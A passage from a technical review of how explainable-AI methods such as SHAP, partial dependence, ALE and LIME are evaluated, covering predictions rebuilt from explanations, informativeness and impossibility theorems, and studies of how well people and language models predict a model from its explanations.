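The middle term is zero. Because the features are independent, the average of f over all cases with a particular value of one feature is that feature's partial dependence value. The average of g over these cases is the same, since the other features' shifted curves average zero. So h averages zero at every value of every feature, which makes it uncorrelated with any sum of one-feature functions, including g − a. The last term doesn't depend on a, and the first term is smallest when a equals g.

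In case A, the linear surrogate from the previous section, −10 + 30·x1 + 40·x2, makes exactly the same four predictions as the summed curves, although an analyst has to fit the surrogate.

When features are independent, therefore, multiplying the curves by fitted coefficients can't improve them, except by chance. SHAP curves can't do better either, because each feature's share of an interaction averages out within a bin, which makes the SHAP curve a noisier estimate of the partial dependence curve.

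None of this holds when features are dependent. Suppose one applicant in five has both a missed payment and a second loan, and the rest have neither. The model returns 70 for the first group and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 14. The partial dependence curves rise by only 18 and 28, because they average over many imaginary applicants with just one of the two features. Their sum gives predictions of 4.8 and 50.8, for an R² of 0.88. Stretching both curves by a factor of about 1.5 would make the predictions exact.

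The SHAP curves reproduce the model's predictions exactly, without any stretching. The scores are −6 and −8 for an applicant with neither feature and 24 and 32 for one with both, so adding the mean prediction of 14 gives the model's predictions of 0 and 70. However, this doesn't show that SHAP divides the scores correctly between the features. Invented scores that assigned everything to the missed payment would also reproduce the predictions exactly, because either feature alone is enough to identify the prediction.

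### Results on real and artificial data

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets and 9 artificial designs in which they controlled correlations and interactions. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (another kind of model that learns smooth functions) on each. They repeated everything on 20 random splits, computing the explanations from three quarters of the rows and testing the predictors on the rest. The table gives the average R² against the black box on the real data.

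| Method | Nothing fitted but the level | Curves rescaled by regression | Curves shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

In the last column, Selbæk and Hammer checked the test itself by keeping the heights of each curve but assigning them to the wrong feature values. Every method then did worse than predicting the mean, so a predictor needs curves of the right shape to score well.

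SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. It lost on all five artificial designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005, as expected from the theorem. The small difference between partial dependence and ALE could easily be due to chance, which is surprising because Apley designed ALE for correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that interactions may cancel ALE's advantage, but they didn't test this.

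Rescaling shrinks SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018. Regression can only stretch or flatten a curve, so most of partial dependence's deficit came from the scale of its curves. LIME gains even more because its local regressions include a penalty that shrinks the slopes, which leaves its curves too flat.

The binning, which averages over real cases only, might also explain part of the results for SHAP and LIME. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer put the black box's own predictions through the same bins, without any explanation, and rescaled the resulting curves. The average R² was 0.781, below the 0.823 for SHAP, and they conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its scores.

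After rescaling, the control is equivalent to using scores made by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean equally among all features. Such scores contain no information about the features' relative contributions, yet their R² is within 0.042 of that of the real scores. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that the scores attribute predictions to the right features. Replacing marginal Tree SHAP scores with path-dependent ones also changed the R² by less than 0.001, although in the lending example this choice can reverse the ranking of the two features.

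### Rescaling as a test for dependence

If rescaling can't help when features are independent, any real improvement suggests that they are dependent. This check takes one extra regression and doesn't require estimating how the features are distributed. On the artificial data, rescaling changed the R² of partial dependence by the following percentages:

| Correlation between features | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
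|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (range over five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

The gain grows with correlation for most models, but its size depends heavily on the type of model. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that this is because trees can only return values based on their leaves, while smooth models can return extreme values for combinations that never occur. Because the random forest had negative results under independence, an analyst also has to know what is normal for a type of model before interpreting a small gain. A curve can be on the wrong scale for other reasons, such as LIME's penalty.

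Selbæk and Hammer estimate that not rescaling lowers R² by 1–2% for correlations typical of real data. This seems too low, because on their own real datasets, rescaling raised the average R² for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%.

When features are dependent, the additive share is also no longer an upper limit for additive explanations. On the real data, 48% of the results for the other three methods exceeded it.

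### Predicting the real outcome

The same predictors can also be compared with the actual outcomes. For datasets with a yes/no outcome, Selbæk and Hammer report the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
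| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 |
| ALE curves | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

These differences look small partly because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. In case A, the summed curves (−10, 20, 30 and 60) rank the applicants in the same order as the lender's model (0, 10, 20 and 70), so they would have the same AUC even though they do not reproduce 14% of the model's variance.

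Selbæk and Hammer think the results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because a lender could keep the more accurate black box and explain it almost as well. But the additive model did slightly better than any set of curves taken from a black box, and its own curves describe it completely. The black box's extra 0.017 presumably comes largely from interactions, which the curves leave out.

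A surrogate that closely matches a model may also fail to predict the outcome well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks and found that some with high fidelity still missed what made the networks more accurate than simple models. In several cases, these surrogates predicted the outcome less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Testing the measures of quality

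Researchers have proposed many other measures of how good an explanation is. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them, along with their own, by damaging explanations. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves, or shuffled them as before, and checked how often the intact explanation scored better. Light noise here means noise with a standard deviation half that of the curve's values.

| Measure | What gets a good score | Intact beat light noise | Intact beat shuffled |
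|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that match the effect of replacing groups of features with their means | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictions | Curves that reproduce the model on new cases | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Scores that barely change when the input changes slightly | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Scores that match the effect of small random changes | 75.7% | 34.7% |
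| Sparseness | Scores concentrated on few features | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | The same, calculated differently | 34.1% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity usually rated the damaged explanation as better, even when the noise was light. Noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. Neither measure is designed to test correctness, and a short explanation can be useful. But both measures would rate an applicant's scores of 45 and 0 above the correct 20 and 25, so a report that lists them under "quality" could mislead readers into thinking the wrong explanation is more accurate.

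Infidelity handled heavier noise but usually scored shuffled curves as better, probably because it depends mostly on the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Max-sensitivity did well, but perhaps only because noise and shuffling both make a curve jagged. A completely flat curve would be perfectly stable and could still be wrong, and the test did not include flattened curves.

Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their measure is the best. Its average over all levels of damage was 0.967, against 0.980 for faithfulness correlation, a difference that could be due to chance. They also admit that damaging curves may favor a measure that works with curves.

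### What the rebuilt predictions leave out

Showing an interaction doesn't improve an explanation's score under this recipe. Adding surfaces for pairs of features would help, but 50 features have 1,225 pairs, and choosing which to include would require the fitting that the recipe avoids. The recipe also doesn't work for contrastive explanations, because a counterfactual gives only one alternative input and its output, which isn't enough to build a curve.

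The results also depend on which datasets are included. Selbæk and Hammer removed a dataset called *magic_telescope* after seeing the results, because partial dependence did so badly on it for one support vector machine that this result dominated the averages. They concede that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theorem describes. They excluded another dataset under a general rule, because most of its columns were yes/no features, whose curves have only two points and hardly distinguish the methods.

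The comparison explained classifiers on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, predictions of exactly 0 or 1 become infinite and need a cut-off. On one dataset where 60% of the predictions were that extreme, the additive share in log-odds was −2.11. The comparison used 20 bins throughout, with no tests of other numbers.

Finally, the new cases came from the same source as the training data, so an explanation's behaviour on unusual inputs had little effect on the results. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly points out that a local surrogate's fidelity can change when an analyst tests it on points from a different distribution.

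### Fitting the curves directly

Tan and colleagues, who recovered a network's medical cut-offs from fitted curves, had already compared explanations as predictors in 2018. They fitted additive surrogates to neural networks and compared them with partial dependence curves, averaged SHAP scores and averaged gradients. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean squared error) against the network's own output, in units that differ between columns.

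| Explanation | Bike rentals | Loan risk | Magic | Pneumonia | Home credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate (smooth curves) | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| SHAP curves | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradient curves | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The surrogate has the lowest error on every dataset, as expected, since only it was fitted to match the network, but the size of its lead varies. On loan risk, partial dependence has more than twice the surrogate's error, while on bike rentals all the methods except the gradient curves do about equally well. The Magic data appear to be the ones that Selbæk and Hammer left out, and partial dependence does poorly on them here as well.

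SHAP does not consistently beat partial dependence in this table, possibly because Tan and colleagues averaged the scores at each distinct feature value rather than in bins. This leaves few cases per average when a feature takes many values.

They also report that adding up the SHAP scores for each case predicts bike rentals with an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's 0.38, and conclude that SHAP excels at local explanation. But the scores for a case sum to the network's prediction by construction, so the similar errors don't support that conclusion.

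A revised version of the paper, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), adds surrogates with interactions. Including pairs of features cut the error against the real outcome from 0.98 to 0.60 on bike rentals, but made almost no difference on pneumonia and home credit.

Correlated features also cause problems for fitted curves. Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded rentals for temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees, retrained the network and fitted new curves. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. The network could have learned the change from either feature, so the second bump may not be an error in the explanation.

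They also tested whether people can use such surrogates. Fifty people with some training in machine learning or a related field each saw one explanation of the bike-rental network. Of those who saw curves for five features, 45% ranked all five correctly by importance and 33% found an error in the data. Of those who saw a four-level decision tree, nobody ranked them all correctly and 8% found the error. But when asked how much a prediction would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 degrees, only 14% of those with two curves answered correctly, while everyone with a two-level tree did. Only 24 people took part in the first comparison and 14 in the second. Still, people evidently don't read the curves exactly, whereas Selbæk and Hammer's recipe uses the exact values of every curve.

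### Models whose true contributions are known

Rebuilding predictions tests the sum of an explanation's parts. To test the individual parts, researchers can build a model from known parts and check whether an explanation recovers them.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, made this comparison on 2,000 random formulas and on models trained on real data, all sums of separate functions. Kernel SHAP came closest to the true contributions, but every method got worse as they added features and interactions. Some methods often failed to return an explanation. SHAP returned one for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%, which makes their averages hard to compare.

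On the real data, they measured error as cosine distance, where 0 means the scores have the right proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the truth.

| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, smooth curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston housing, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Home credit, smooth curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
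| Home credit, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |

The result for partial dependence is odd, because its curves have exactly the right shape for a sum of one-feature functions. This is probably because Carmichael and Scheirer used the curves' raw heights, but corrected the SHAP scores with the true average contributions. With the formula 10·x1 + 20·x2 in case A, an applicant with both features has true contributions of 10 and 20, but the raw heights are 20 and 25 because each includes the other feature's average contribution. These offsets grow with more features, so part of the error in the table probably comes from them and not from a wrong description of the model.

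The comparison also favours SHAP when two features interact, because Carmichael and Scheirer then compare only the sum of the two scores with the truth. For the full lending formula, any scores with the correct sum would pass. They also calculate an index that shows when a comparison is this coarse. Conditional SHAP's poor results are less surprising, since conditional scores also credit features for what they reveal about others and aren't meant to recover a formula.

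Other benchmarks define a correct score for each feature even when features interact, which requires choosing what "correct" means. *XAI-Units* (2025) measures the true attributions from a baseline input. If the baseline is an applicant with neither feature, the lending applicant's correct scores are 30 and 40. Ordinary SHAP scores of 20 and 25 would then count as wrong, although they are correct answers to a different question. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues that earlier tests for tabular data either give one set of correct answers for the whole model, which doesn't suit local explanations, or don't work across different kinds of explanation. It proposes deriving the correct answers for each case by intervening on the features.

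The correct scores are not known for real data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces a new scoring method and artificial data for which the correct scores are known in each case, and the method ranks first on individual explanations. On real data, the paper judged each method's overall feature ranking by retraining models, and the resulting AUCs were all within about 1.7% of one another.

Testing explanation methods on models with known answers is more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* acknowledges that a method that passes on these models may still fail on others. The neural networks that people most want explained usually contain more interactions, and more complicated ones, than any of the formulas in the test.

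## What explanations let a reader conclude about the model

A predictor rebuilt from an explanation shows how much of a model's behaviour the explanation can reproduce on average. A rejected loan applicant instead needs to know what they can infer about the lender's model from one explanation, beyond the prediction itself. Theorists study this by working out which other models would have given the same explanation, while experimenters give people explanations and ask them to predict what the model will do.

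### Which models an explanation rules out

The applicant in case A has both a missed payment and a second loan. This applicant might know the prediction of 70, the marginal Shapley scores of 20 and 25, and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, but many models fit these facts. The output for somebody with only a second loan can be any number c. The output must then be c − 10 for somebody with only a missed payment and 40 − 2c for somebody with neither.

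| Model | Neither | Missed payment only | Second loan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's (c = 20) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| c = 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| c = 80 | −120 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

In the last model, a clean payment record would raise the applicant's risk score from 70 to 80, even though the missed payment still gets +20. But the applicant can conclude much more from the same explanation if they also know that risk scores are never negative, because c then has to be between 10 and 20. Repaying the second loan would then lower the score to between 0 and 10, and a clean payment record would lower it to between 10 and 20.

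Günther and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general test:

1. Start with F, the set of all functions that the model could be, given what the reader already knows. F might contain all decision trees, for example.
2. Keep the functions that give the right prediction for the case. Call this set F_predict.
3. Of these, keep the functions that would also get the same explanation. Call this set F_explain.
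4. Draw other cases at random, and compare the combinations of outputs that the two sets can produce on them.

An explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample S,

Pr(F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S) > 0,

where "on S" means the combinations of outputs that a set can produce on the sample. If the two sets can produce exactly the same combinations with probability 1, however many cases one draws, the explanation is uninformative. In the lending example, the prediction leaves three outputs free and the scores leave only one, so the scores are informative.

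An explanation can rule out a few functions and still not limit what the model might output for other applicants. The gradient of a decision tree is 0 almost everywhere, so a gradient of 0 shows only that no split passes exactly through the applicant being explained. This excludes some trees, but the remaining trees can still give any other applicant any output that was possible before.

### Complex models and simple ones

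The main results are for features that can take any value, such as income. They include anchors, which are rules such as "income above 40,000 and debts below 5,000". The model makes the same decision for a stated share of the cases an anchor covers, and this share is called the anchor's precision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model could only be |
|---|---|---|
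| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with bounded slope and curvature |
| Marginal SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | A tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
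| The nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for SHAP scores shows how little one explanation reveals about a model's other predictions. Suppose the features are income and debts, and an applicant earns exactly 30,000 and owes exactly 5,000. The marginal value function uses only the mean prediction and the predictions for inputs that share at least one of these exact values. If the features are continuous, the probability that any other applicants we draw match either value exactly is zero, however many we draw. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put a tiny box around each of them and give each box any output, without changing its predictions for inputs that share a value with the first applicant. The boxes may shift the mean slightly, but the tree can offset this elsewhere. The first applicant's SHAP scores then stay the same, whatever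 predictions we chose for the others.

The result holds even for models that sum one-feature functions, if each function can be a tree of any depth. SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly for such models, but a reader who knows what an income of 30,000 contributes still can't infer what an income of 30,001 contributes.

Correlation can also make SHAP scores uninformative, because marginal scores depend partly on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur.

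A reader who has the nearest counterfactual knows that every input closer to the original case gets the original decision. If the counterfactual might not be the nearest, the reader learns only the decision at that one point. Günther and colleagues say that practical tools never guarantee the nearest one. That seems too sweeping, since exact searches exist for linear classifiers and single decision trees, but it fairly describes most searches on large models. For functions with a bounded slope, even an arbitrary counterfactual is informative if the explanation includes its score, because inputs close enough to it must get the same decision.

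An explanation can be informative and still tell the reader little about the model. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves. By the proof's count, such a tree can still give arbitrary outputs for 63 other cases if the reader knows only the prediction, and for 62 if the reader also has a counterfactual. That difference makes the counterfactual informative, but it would hardly help an applicant. A depth limit also restricts ensembles less, because the sum of 100 trees of depth 6 can be as complex as a single tree of depth 600. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They recommend that explanations come with facts about the model, such as how quickly its output can change.

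The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors don't overlap. But the framework only lets a reader rule out a function with certainty. A reader who has seen 10,000 explanations that follow a smooth pattern could reasonably conclude that the model is probably smooth, but the framework doesn't cover probabilistic conclusions. It also doesn't cover curves for the whole model, such as partial dependence and ALE. A similar proof might work for partial dependence, since a model can change its output in a tiny region and offset that change elsewhere to keep the average the same, but the paper doesn't attempt one.

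People can deliberately make explanations of a harmful model look harmless, but the negative results also hold when the provider is honest.

### Does raising a feature raise the output?

An applicant may have a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the risk score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether additive scores can answer it. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, marginal SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature the score its own function would get alone. The paper's theorem covers additive scores with this property.

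Suppose a reader uses a feature's score to decide between two claims about what happens near the case, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the claim. The theorem states that, for any rule the reader might use,

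specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat it.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The reference data must include some values outside the range the question is about, and the model must come from a class that allows any behaviour inside that range to be combined with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

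A feature's additive score does not show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the prediction. With only one feature, the score is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two models use only income, and both return 70 for an applicant who earns 30,000. Between 25,000 and 35,000, the output rises with income in one model and falls in the other. We can adjust what each model returns for people who earn over 60,000 until both have an average prediction of 50. Income then gets a score of +20 in both models. The example also works with more features if both models ignore them.

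Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem showed that an explanation must fit badly in some neighbourhood. This result is more serious because the failure can occur right around the case being explained. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and finds that scoring groups of features can avoid it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores showed if the output rose or fell, and if it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, a smoothed version of them and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably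 because the questions were about small changes. On images, every method was close to guessing.

One of the two ways around the theorem is to restrict the model and tell the reader about the restriction. In the earlier income example, an applicant earns 30,000, the mean is 50,000 and income scores −20. A reader who knows that the model is linear can divide −20 by the −20,000 difference from the mean and conclude that the risk rises by one point for each additional 1,000 of income. Without that knowledge, the reader couldn't even tell from the −20 whether risk rises or falls with income.

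The other way is to run the model on the inputs in question. Suppose a feature can move by up to δ, the output can't change faster than L per unit, and we want to detect a change of at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries find it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ,

and never report a change where there is none. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for a probability of about 90%.

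ICE lines and counterfactuals show how the model's output responds to changes in its inputs, but only for the changes they include. A loan applicant usually can't run the model to test other changes, so someone at the lender or a regulator has to test the relevant ones.

### How well people predict a model

In practice, readers may conclude more or less from an explanation than the mathematics allows. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early experiment to isolate the effect of explanations. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

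In one task, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other task, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of that input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the right answer.

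The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The last two columns regroup the same predictions by task.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Similar known case (prototype) | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
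| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Accuracy without explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on income data and prototypes on edited inputs. Chance alone would produce about one. LIME, a local surrogate, did better than the counterfactual steps on the income data, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so this is weak evidence that LIME is better. Students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly. On the income data, they gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating, although it hardly changed their accuracy.

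One reason for such weak results could be that the explanations were wrong about the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt by simulating an AI whose rule they knew. The AI put a curve in class A if it had a peak at a certain place and in class B if it had a valley there. Each curve also had similar peaks and valleys elsewhere. The 200 participants saw curves with a region highlighted, as in a feature attribution, and predicted the AI's choice. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

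| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with full overlap, participants' prediction accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower at 70% overlap and 0.87 lower at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. With full overlap, some people predicted very well while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so even a perfectly correct attribution didn't help everybody. Highlighting shows which parts of the input the AI used but not what pattern it detected there, and many participants never worked that out. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern.

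These results also make it hard to know how much small differences between methods matter to readers, including those in the automated rebuilding test.

### Weights, rules and curves

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two global surrogates of the same neural network, a linear model and a decision tree. They did this for two networks, one that classified wines and one that classified mushrooms. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. Some of the 340 participants saw the linear model's weights, some saw the tree, and some saw a mixture. Participants predicted the network's output in 40 cases, with the surrogate hidden in some of them. In 40 other cases, they had to change one feature so that the output changed.

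On the mushroom data, people who could see the surrogate tree predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly, and people who could see the surrogate weights predicted 65.6%. Accuracy fell to 63.9% when the tree was hidden, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. On the wine data, with the surrogates hidden, people given the weights predicted more accurately than people given the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). They also succeeded more often at changing the wine network's output (43.6% against 26.8%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage on the mushroom data partly to less linear relationships in those data.

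Interviews with 24 other people suggest why the weights were easier to remember. Some people remembered which features counted for or against an outcome and looked at whether each value was high or low, without multiplying weights by feature values, much as they might read a list of attributions. However, these were people who could follow the explanations, since another 300 failed a comprehension test and didn't take part.

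Fewer studies have tested curves. In a study of 25 people, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared two models of bike rentals. One showed the effect of the hour as separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off. The other showed one main curve plus heatmaps for the interactions. Participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the hour's effect with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps. Among the 13 with advanced knowledge of machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%. Participants all saw the two models in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The curves also came from models that are interpretable by design, but they look much like regional partial dependence plots, which is some reason to expect such plots to be easier to read than surfaces.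 In *FINCH* (2025), even experienced users who knew SHAP had the most trouble with the display of interactions.

None of these experiments compares SHAP scores or partial dependence curves with a surrogate of the same black box by measuring how well people predict the black box's outputs. A non-exhaustive search of recent studies found no such comparison either. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave 20 people partial dependence plots, permutation importance and SHAP, but it aimed to measure usability and satisfaction. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how well 316 people understood feature importance and ICE plots, but it compared ways of guiding readers through these explanations.

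Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict the decisions of a fifth, which followed rules they weren't given. Some rules required two trigger words together (AND), and others required only one of several (OR). With single-feature SHAP scores, the readers confused the two kinds of rule and almost always failed when a text contained only some of the words that an AND rule required. Adding the sign of each pairwise interaction between words raised accuracy from 80% to 98% for one reader and from 75% to 96% for another, but helped a third only slightly and the fourth not at all.

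The lender's rejection rule is also an AND, since it takes both a missed payment and a second loan to reach 50 points. Scores of 20 and 25 don't show this, and a human reader could easily make the same mistake. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can answer without using the explanations they are given, so the models' accuracy is weak evidence of how much an explanation would help a person.
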